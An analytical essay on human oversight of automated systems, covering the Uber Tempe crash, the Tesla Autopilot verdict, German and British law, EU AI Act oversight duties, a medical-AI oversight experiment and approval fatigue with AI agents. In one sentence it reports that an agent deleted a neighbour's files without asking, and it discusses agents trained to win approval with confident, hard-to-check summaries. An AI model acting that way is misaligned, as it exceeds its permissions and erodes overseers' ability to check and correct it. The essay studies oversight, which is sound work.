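Mock jurors learn at the outset what each party did and knew, but after a real crash, investigators must find out what the machine detected and what the overseer could have seen. A prosecutor or plaintiff then chooses whom to accuse. The best-documented case began on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Uber paid her to watch the road and the system, and to take control in an emergency.

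### Six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | The automated system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 71 km/h | Looked down towards the centre console |
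| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, registered an emergency and held back the brakes | Looked up about a second before impact |
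| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Took the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg well before the crash, but the software couldn't predict her path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, and it treated any object without a position history as stationary. Once it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second because Uber was worried about false alarms, and it did not alert the driver during that second. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not use it just to reduce the impact.

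According to the car's data, the late alert announced that the car was slowing down, and Vasquez took the wheel herself. The crash was therefore a silent error that Uber relied on the driver to notice unaided, rather than a case of the AI handing her control at the last second, as Avery describes it.

A law journal post, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation, but the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to brake. The lower figure assumes that the driver first saw her as the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before the impact. Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, put the time at 1.8 seconds in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from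 the 3.9 seconds available.

That subtraction understates the time, because a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would cover at a steady speed. Police found that the car could slow by about 9 metres per second every second on that road. At 71 km/h, or 19.7 metres a second, its stopping distance was

19.7² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 21.6 metres

The car was that far from Herzberg a little over a second before the impact. A driver who first saw her 3.9 seconds before it would therefore have had about 2.7 seconds to react, or slightly less because brakes take a moment to reach full force. Vasquez looked up too late to avoid the collision.

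It is less certain how visible Herzberg was. She appears on the dashcam video only about two seconds before the impact, and according to Kratter and Morrison, Tempe's police chief first said that the collision would have been hard to avoid whether the car or a person was driving. The NTSB found that the video made the road look much darker than it was. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague in dark clothes from 194 metres away. But the officer was driving at 8 km/h and knew that someone would be there, so the test overstates how far away a driver without warning would have seen her. The NTSB concluded only that an attentive driver would "likely" have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

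### What Vasquez was looking at

Vasquez looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

Her lawyers disputed this. In *Demand For Dismissal*, Kratter and Morrison (2022) say that she was only listening to the programme, which Uber allowed, and that the phone playing it lay on the passenger seat. They say the phone near her knee was her work phone, which Uber required her to check constantly for messages. But Vasquez had told the NTSB that her work phone was on the passenger seat, her personal phone was in her purse, and she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records show no such use. The change of story weakens the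 lawyers' version, but it was never tested at trial.

The dispute matters for judging her duty. If she was watching television, she neglected her job. But if she was reading messages that Uber required her to read, the company had given her two duties that nobody can perform at once.

### The safeguards that Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking. Uber had these switch off whenever its software was driving, partly because its radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British testing organisation also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed substantially.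 After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by changing its radar frequency, and kept Volvo's system on.

Until the autumn of 2017, a second operator sat in the passenger seat and recorded events on a laptop. Uber also removed that operator and gave the task to the driver, who used a tablet on the dashboard. The NTSB found that this added to the driver's work and took away someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. According to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), staff who trained the operators were uneasy about the change, and some operators found it harder to stay off their phones. Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division urged the company to bring back the second operator.

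Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, so it knew about the problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. Reviewing one trip like her last would have shown her repeatedly looking down.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed several contributing causes, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The agency states that it does not assign fault or blame.

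### One defendant

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney of another county. In a short letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case. She didn't explain this conclusion in the letter. She recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", which is a question about capacity.

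A grand jury then indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty, as KJZZ's *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death* (2020) reports. The charge required a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Kratter and Morrison argued that prosecutors had wrongly let the grand jury compare her with the driver of an ordinary car rather than with another person monitoring a fully automated one.

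That comparison could help or hurt Vasquez. Someone who monitors a machine for hours is more likely to lose concentration than someone who steers, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But her job was almost entirely to watch, and Uber had trained its operators on a closed course to look out for jaywalkers, so a reasonable person in her position might have been more watchful than an ordinary driver. The lawyers say the grand jury indicted her only "by the slimmest of margins". Ordinary people seem divided too. In the study by Copp and colleagues, only a little over half favoured criminal responsibility for a driver whose company required her to watch.

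The case never went to trial because Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she admitted an "undesignated" felony, which the court could later reclassify as a misdemeanour.

Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Unlike homicide, it doesn't require proof that the defendant caused a death. The conviction therefore fits a breach of the duty to monitor better than responsibility for Herzberg's death. Many participants in the late-handover experiments seem to have made a similar judgment, blaming the driver for the lapse before the crash.

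### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes operators who are blamed for a system's failure although they had only limited control over what happened. The blame they absorb protects the system, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Avery recounts that a faulty device caused the autopilot to disconnect and that the pilots then made a series of fatal errors. Air France already knew of the fault and was replacing the device on other aircraft. Elish observes that the public and the official report both focused on the pilots and treated the mechanical fault as an afterthought.

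The Tempe case partly fits this description. Several decisions at Uber made the crash more likely, but only the person in the driver's seat faced a criminal charge. Her lawyers also accused Uber of steering the police investigation towards her. They had an interest in making that accusation, and the NTSB's findings don't depend on it.

But Uber did receive some of the blame. Most of the findings in the NTSB report concern the company or the authorities that let it test. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state eight days after the crash, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family two days later. The NTSB report treats the operator's lapse as something that a competent company would have anticipated, which is almost the reverse of Elish's account of Flight 447. If the operator in Tempe was a crumple zone, absorbing blame for the failures of a larger system, it was under the criminal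 law.

The other part of Elish's idea, limited control, fits Vasquez's case less well, because she had a working brake, a clear line of sight and probably more than two seconds to react. At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Uber had relied on her to be its "eyes and ears" and that she had failed in that role, according to 12News' *Backup driver of self-driving Uber car takes plea deal for fatal crash*. The evidence that she knew her duty is strong. Uber's procedures required operators to monitor the road, keep their hands hovering above the wheel and intervene in emergencies, and the company could dismiss them for using a phone while driving. She had finished at least three weeks of training and had driven the same route 73 times. Arizona law also forbids drivers to watch television.

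Even a clear duty can be one that many people will predictably break. Wired reports that Flavio Beltran, an Uber operator, had designed the poster warning his colleagues not to pick up their phones. In early 2018, while alone in a car, he photographed a plane's vapour trail, and Uber fired him. Beltran accepted that he had broken the main rule, but said he wouldn't have done it with a second person beside him. Another operator typed on his phone while the car drove and had no memory of it until managers showed him the video.

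These stories suggest that the two views are compatible. The prosecutor was right that Vasquez had a clear duty and could have met it at the moment that mattered, at least if she was watching a programme rather than reading work messages. Her defenders were also right that Uber had good reason to expect such lapses and had removed most of the safeguards that might have caught one. The idea of the moral crumple zone therefore works better as a criticism of the unexplained decision not to charge Uber than as a defence of Vasquez.

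### A jury divides the fault

Civil courts can divide responsibility more easily, because a jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. Benavides died, and Angulo suffered severe injuries.

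McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who then took Tesla to trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*. They argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. CBT News reports that Tesla blamed McGee alone. In August 2025, the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee.

According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These sums are Tesla's 33% share of the $129 million in losses the jury found, with the driver bearing the other two-thirds of the fault. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. More than four-fifths of the $243 million award against Tesla was therefore not based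 on the division of fault.

Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, partly because the jury had heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. The company had earlier refused to settle for $60 million (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

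Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition of business groups filed briefs supporting the company. The coalition objects to a duty on car makers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The page listed the appeal as pending as of its latest entry, dated 9 July 2026. If the appeals court accepts that objection, car makers will have less legal reason to guard against drivers' foreseeable inattention, which the NTSB found Uber had failed to do.

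### How well did the experiments predict the verdict?

This jury put more of the fault on the driver than on the car or its maker, as participants in the experiments usually did when a driver was supposed to be watching.

These studies were much less useful for predicting the maker's share. The car's side received about 15% when Avery asked about the company, roughly a third in the study by Beckers and colleagues, and 44% in the first experiment by Awad and colleagues. The last two figures are rough conversions, because those participants rated each party separately. The jury's 33% falls in the middle, but the range is so wide that the jury's figure was likely to fall within it.

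Awad and colleagues also expected juries to lean towards absolving car makers. This jury did put most of the fault on the driver, but it also awarded punitive damages against Tesla, so it hardly absolved the company. The difference may be partly because the experiments described a single drive, whereas the jurors heard evidence about how Tesla had designed and marketed Autopilot over several years. Reading that a car stayed in its lane gives a participant no grounds for punishing the company that built it.

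One verdict can't refute the forecast, though. Plaintiffs tend to take their strongest cases to trial, and McGee's settlement left Tesla as the only defendant. A fairer test would need the results of many trials, including those that manufacturers win.

### When the law lets a driver look away

Vasquez and McGee both had to supervise constantly. Some countries now allow the driver of an approved automated car to do something else, and their laws have to specify when that permission ends.

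Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, in force since June 2017, lets drivers turn their attention away from the traffic and the controls while an approved system drives. They must stay alert enough to take back control without delay when the system prompts them to, or when they recognise, or must recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold. Section 1a requires the system to prompt drivers early enough to give them sufficient time to take over.

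Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While an authorised system is driving, that person generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, but remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance. The protection ends if the car issues a "transition demand" and the time allowed for taking over runs out. An authorised car must allow enough time for a takeover and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

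The Act became law in May 2024, but the protection depends on further regulations and on a regulator authorising particular cars. In 2025, the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

Three failures show how differently these rules treat a driver. In the first, the car fails to react to a pedestrian and gives no warning. In the second, it signals the driver to take over two seconds before a crash. In the third, it gives no warning as it drives towards flood water that covers the whole road.

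| Failure | Constant supervision | German section 1b | British Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | At fault if an attentive driver could have prevented the harm | Usually not at fault | Protected |
| Two-second warning | Should have been watching already | At fault only for culpable delay or for not staying ready | Protected for the two seconds; the car should not have been authorised |
| Hazard anyone could see | At fault | Must take over if the flood makes it obvious that the system is outside its intended use | Protected |

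When an automated system makes an error without warning, a driver who is lawfully reading has no reason to look up. A rule requiring constant supervision would make that driver responsible for the system's mistake, but only if watching the road would have helped. If a pedestrian had stepped out from behind a lorry half a second before the impact, even this rule would give no good ground for blaming the driver for the pedestrian's death.

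A badly written law could do most harm when the driver gets only two seconds' warning. A rule that simply required drivers to take over when asked would put them at fault for failing to do what most people can't do. The German rule avoids this by requiring a response without *culpable* delay, and a driver who was reading and needs four seconds to look up and grasp the situation hasn't delayed culpably. A driver who had fallen asleep would be in a weaker position, having failed to stay ready. The British Act relies more on the regulator to refuse authorisation to cars with such short transition periods. If one were authorised, its user would lose the Act's protection after two seconds, however unreasonable the demand.

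The German and British rules differ on the flood. German law expects the driver to act, but it also permits the driver to look away, and flood water that is obvious to someone watching the road may not be obvious to someone reading an email. The duty is easier to apply to signs that would reach a distracted driver, such as other cars sounding their horns or the car braking hard for no reason. The duty also doesn't cover every visible danger. A child standing in the road doesn't in itself show that the system is outside its intended use, although the car's failure to slow down might.

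A German court would have to decide after the event what had been obvious, so hindsight bias could affect its judgment. The British rule largely avoids this problem, because the car's records can show whether it issued a demand and when the time to respond ran out. But the Act also seems to protect a user who sees the flood, has time to brake and does nothing. The law commissions whose 2022 report led to the Act accepted this because, they reasoned, a car isn't safe enough to drive itself if it depends on a person to notice things without a clear and timely demand.

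Many people would probably still blame that user, even without a prosecution. Participants in the two-driver experiments judged a passenger harshly for not using an override. The British Act therefore departs furthest from ordinary judgments. Victims in Britain are still compensated, because the car's insurer must pay for harm the car causes while driving itself. In Germany, the car's keeper is liable to the victim even if nobody was at fault.

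German and British law let a driver look away from the road only if the car's system has official approval. Uber's was a prototype, so neither law would have excused Vasquez from watching the road. Arizona, by contrast, required only that someone be able to direct a test car if necessary. In 2018 it didn't require Uber to apply for permission or to show how it would keep a lone driver attentive.

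## Designing an oversight job whose duties can be met

If Arizona had made Uber show how it would keep a lone driver attentive, the company would have had to think about what one person can do for hours in a car that drives itself. The EU's AI Act takes this approach to human oversight by placing the legal duties on the organisations that build and use high-risk systems, so they must create an oversight job that a person can do.

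### What the AI Act requires, and when

Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues list five things that the assigned person must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
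- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to give the oversight job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it.

These provisions describe what the overseer must be *able* to do. They don't require the overseer to catch any particular error, so missing one does not in itself breach Article 14 or 26. Any duty to catch it comes from elsewhere, such as professional rules or the job description, which the deployer writes.

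Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

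A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by August 2030 even if its design stays the same. A private clinic that buys a diagnostic tool in 2027 and never changes it might never have to meet Article 26. The amendment also weakened an existing duty on employers, who had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough and now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

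### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

Article 14 relies on a suitable person being able to notice when a system malfunctions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had scripted its advice to get worse. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further sign of a malfunction.

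Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others had to answer first and could then revise their answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to stop people from simply adopting the AI's answer.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where guessing would have scored 50%. Cognitive forcing, which made some participants commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, didn't help. Those participants scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for the others. Their unaided first answers were about as accurate as before, so the recordings hadn't become harder, and their scores fell because they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

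Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. For the early decline, this is hardly surprising. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The share of recordings on which they disagree is

0.8 × (1 − AI accuracy) + 0.2 × AI accuracy

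The doctor and the AI would disagree on 26% of recordings if the AI is right 90% of the time, and on 44% if it is right 60% of the time. Over ten recordings, the doctor would see about four disagreements with the less accurate AI instead of two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the last block, however, the same doctor would disagree with the AI on about eight recordings out of ten. The published procedure includes no feedback on who was right, so participants had to decide whether to doubt the machine or themselves. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves. A drop in participants' confidence in their unaided answers supports this, since those answers were no less accurate. The researchers also say that confidence fell faster than trust in the AI, but the evidence for that is weaker, because both fell by about 0.4 points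 on a five-point scale over the whole experiment and the drop in confidence only became statistically clear sooner.

Participants in the experiment saw ten pieces of advice, several of which contradicted their own judgment, from a system with an excellent reputation. None of them could see that all ten were errors. Most people, including a patient's family, would probably still expect a doctor to notice a machine that is wrong ten times in a row. Participants in Franklin and colleagues' study blamed drivers most for mistakes in simple situations, and those in Lima and colleagues' study assumed that supervisors knew more about what a supervised machine was doing.

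The participants' level of experience didn't affect the results. The experiment took place in a laboratory, without patients or other clinical information. The AI also failed much faster and more completely than most real systems do, and a slower failure would probably be even harder to notice.

### When a human check makes things worse

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The human and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the human alone. In the first block, the human and the AI together failed the first standard, with 81% accuracy compared with 90% for the AI alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than the participants working unaided.

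Whether a hospital should keep the doctor in the process therefore depends on how often the AI fails. Suppose it either works as it did in the first block or fails completely, as in the last, and let *q* be the share of cases in which it has failed. The doctor and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone if

81.45 × (1 − q) + 58.33 × q > 90 × (1 − q)

This is true only when *q* is above about 13%. A hospital whose diagnostic system failed completely in one case out of eight would surely find out by other means. The 13% figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from a single experiment and assumes that a missed murmur is no worse than a false alarm. But it shows why adding a person to a reliable system doesn't necessarily make it safer.

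The hospital could find out because it sees more cases than any one doctor. If 48 doctors each read ten recordings, the hospital has 480 readings to compare with the AI's. On the assumptions above, a rise in disagreement from 26% to 44% would be unmistakable. This gives the hospital a reason to record each doctor's answer before the doctor sees the AI's, even though doing so didn't make doctors more accurate. The AI can't have influenced those first answers, so they are an independent check on it.

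Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight that fit this division of labour. In *real-time* oversight, a person corrects individual outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report. In *systemic* oversight, specialists track the system's performance over many cases and retrain or redesign it. In *compliance* oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual requirements. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had to detect a systemic failure with only the tools for real-time oversight.

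### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control and the intention to avert the risk. These can help a hospital recognize when choosing better doctors or telling them to be more careful would be pointless.

The causal power an overseer needs depends on the task. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing an admissions tool may need only the ability to disregard its ranking and report the problem. An override available for only a split second gives the overseer no real power.

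The participants in the heart-sound experiment had causal power, because they could overrule every piece of advice. But they didn't know that the advice had become worthless, and giving them more authority wouldn't have changed that.

A second role can weaken an overseer's intention to correct errors. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct unfairness in an AI's ranking. If the only way to correct it is to interview people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Holding overseers accountable doesn't always help, because an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let an error stand to avoid explaining the decision.

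Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility depends on the first three conditions, so an employer can't make someone morally responsible just by assigning them the role of overseer. All four conditions come in degrees, so the employer has to decide how much of each is enough for a given task.

The AI Act covers the first three conditions better than the fourth, since it contains little about the overseer's motives. It names automation bias but not exhaustion or boredom, and it requires overseers to understand the system's output but doesn't mention its input. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by van de Sande and colleagues that makes time to assess the outputs a separate condition. This is useful because time is the easiest thing for an employer to cut.

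*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 exam answers, which left less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI was weak, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Some chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though that is no particular reason to expect errors in them. Participants also wanted a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities.

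### Approving everything

AI agents make all four conditions harder to meet, because the overseer is usually also the user who wants the task finished. A coding agent, for example, may repeatedly ask permission to run commands or change files. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, and users stop reading them closely. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss this "approval fatigue" and argue that interfaces make it worse by producing plans, explanations and logs faster than anyone can read them. Experienced developers take shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or by assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

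The main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who leave work to a machine get less practice at it, and so become less able to judge the machine's work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. The evidence that it already applies to AI agents is thinner than the slogan implies, and includes users' own reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. Approval fatigue doesn't depend on this loss of skill, because even a skilled overseer can stop reading requests by the two-hundredth of the day.

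Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents to treat a user's approval as a sign of success, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next version of the agent would then be harder to oversee. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

One of their remedies is to ask for fewer approvals. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and a careful check takes one minute. The user would spend three hours and twenty minutes a day on approvals, which few people would keep up. If 190 of the requests are for steps that are easy to undo, such as editing a draft copy, the agent could take those steps without approval and present them together for later review. The user could then spend three minutes on each of the other ten and finish the approvals in half an hour. The danger is sorting the requests wrongly.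 In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the restaurant owner's agent deleted a neighbour's files without asking, so permanent deletion would have to require approval.

An employer can also plant known errors in the agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them, or watch for reviews that become shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance. These measures become less reliable once overseers have a reason to improve their scores, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and separating the overseer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved.

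Some of these measures may not work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers record their own view before seeing the machine's, and cite earlier research in support, but this technique failed in the heart-sound experiment. It may still protect the overseer legally, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. An employer could therefore adopt a procedure that makes its overseers look diligent in court without helping them catch more errors.

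Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. People may well adapt to agents, but they may do so by approving requests without reading them.

### A job description for the bank clerk

The bank clerk who left a house deposit frozen had four hundred payments an hour to review, or nine seconds for each. The bank could design a job with duties the clerk could meet, although the AI Act wouldn't require it to. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

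Suppose a proper check takes four minutes, because the clerk has to look at the customer's history, the recipient and any documents. With regular breaks, even a diligent clerk can check only about 12 payments an hour, or 3% of those the software freezes. The bank has to decide which 3% the clerk will see, and accept responsibility for the other 97%. Sterz and colleagues include this kind of preselection among the design features that can help an overseer.

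The sensible choice is the payments for which a wrong freeze would do the most harm before anyone else could correct it. The job description might then look like this:

| Failure | Signal | Time allowed | Clerk's authority | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine payment frozen shortly before a deadline | Case appears in the urgent queue, with the deadline and documents | Open within 30 minutes; four minutes to check | Release it, or pass it to the fraud team | Clerk for making the listed checks; bank for the length of the queue |
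| Customer complains about a freeze | Call or message marked as a complaint | 15 minutes | Release it, or pass it to the fraud team | Clerk for responding |
| Several similar payments wrongly frozen in one day | Counter on the screen turns red at three | Before the shift ends | Suspend freezes of that type and alert the data team | Clerk for raising the alarm; data team for the repair |
| Software slowly becomes less accurate | Weekly share of freezes that staff reverse | One week | None | Data team |
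| Wrong freeze that never enters the urgent queue | Customer's reply to an automatic message | One working day | None | Bank, which compensates the customer |
| Fraudulent payment that the software lets through | None that the clerk can see | None | None | Bank |

The first three rows describe real-time oversight, and the fourth describes systemic oversight. The clerk has no duty to notice a gradual decline, something participants in the heart-sound experiment largely failed to do. The data team can notice it, as long as staff record every reversal.

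The description also has to say how certain the clerk should be. If a deposit of €40,000 turns out to be fraudulent, releasing it loses €40,000. If it is genuine, leaving it frozen costs the customer, say, €15,000 in fees and a lost purchase. With a chance *p* of fraud, releasing is better when

40,000 × p < 15,000 × (1 − p)

so the clerk should release the payment if the chance of fraud is below about 27%. Without such a rule, a clerk who is worried about blame will tend to leave the payment frozen. People judged a wrong override more harshly than a missed one in both the car and the radiology experiments, and a released payment that turns out to be fraudulent is a wrong override with the clerk's name on it. The bank should therefore state that a clerk who made the checks and followed the rule has done the job properly, even if the money is gone.

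That statement would help with the clerk's intentions, and so would a salary that doesn't depend on the number of cases closed or on fraud losses alone. The other conditions need practical tests. The bank should confirm that the release button releases the money, since a choice that changes nothing can still make people feel responsible. It should also check that the fraud team answers in time. To help with self-control, it could have the clerk alternate two hours of reviewing with other work.

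To find out whether the job can be done, the bank could plant ten errors among each week's cases. A clerk who normally catches 90% of wrong freezes would miss three or more of the ten in about 7% of weeks. A clerk whose catch rate had fallen to 50% would miss that many in about 95% of weeks. Three misses in a week would be a reasonable trigger for rest or retraining. If the bank cut clerks' pay for these misses, clerks would start looking for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

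Even the good clerk misses one planted error in ten, so nobody could meet a duty to catch every wrong freeze. In the table, the clerk is answerable for the checks instead. In the original case, the clerk would be at fault for ignoring a deposit at the top of the urgent queue. The bank would be at fault if the software had failed to mark the payment as urgent, or if thirty urgent cases had arrived in the same hour.

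### Should the law require oversight at all?

Most employers have much less reason than this imaginary bank to design the job so carefully, and critics doubt that the law should rely on them to do it. According to the BMJ (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents that call for this kind of human involvement. According to Sterz and colleagues' summary of the criticism, there is little evidence that people can reliably improve a system's decisions, and requiring oversight may legitimise systems that aren't good enough. Green would require evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

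The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn that a human in the loop can end up as someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues support oversight but share this concern, warning that a poorly designed role creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Critics also find it ironic that organisations often introduce AI because it makes fewer mistakes than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

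One alternative is to make the system safe enough to work with little supervision. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes Price's proposal to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, then have experts check random samples once it is in use. Suppose the experts checked 20 heart-sound classifications a week and raised the alarm if five or more were wrong. An AI that was right 90% of the time would trigger a false alarm in about 4% of weeks. If its accuracy fell to 60%, the experts would catch the decline within a week about 95% of the time, far more reliably than the participants in the experiment did. The checks would not protect patients whom the AI misdiagnosed during that week, so this method suits errors that a hospital can still correct a few days later.

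Defenders of oversight reply that people do catch some errors and that better design helps them catch more. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which human operators spotted a system's mistakes. They also describe a design in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from the proposed set. The design restricts the overseer's options to direct attention to the uncertain cases.

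Mitchell and colleagues consider the more radical objection that better-trained AI will soon make oversight unnecessary. They answer that today's safety rules still depend on oversight, and that developers train AI partly on human approval, which is a poor guide if the people giving it are tired or easily persuaded.

The heart-sound experiment supports both sides. Participants corrected some of the AI's errors, so they were more accurate than the failing AI alone, but they would have been more accurate still without its advice. Neither result can be generalised to every kind of oversight, because performance depends heavily on what the overseer can see and how long they have. The critics' case is stronger against rules that only require a person to be present than against a rule that makes the deployer prove that the person can do the job.

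The AI Act could become such a rule. It requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but doesn't say how to measure this, and Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what the word means. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and could use them to ask deployers to test overseers with planted errors under the normal workload and keep the results. A deployer whose overseers failed the test would have to improve the job or add other safeguards. Suppose the bank's clerks still missed half of the planted errors when they were rested and had their four minutes. The bank could then no longer count them as a safeguard, and would have to repair the software or stop it from freezing house deposits.
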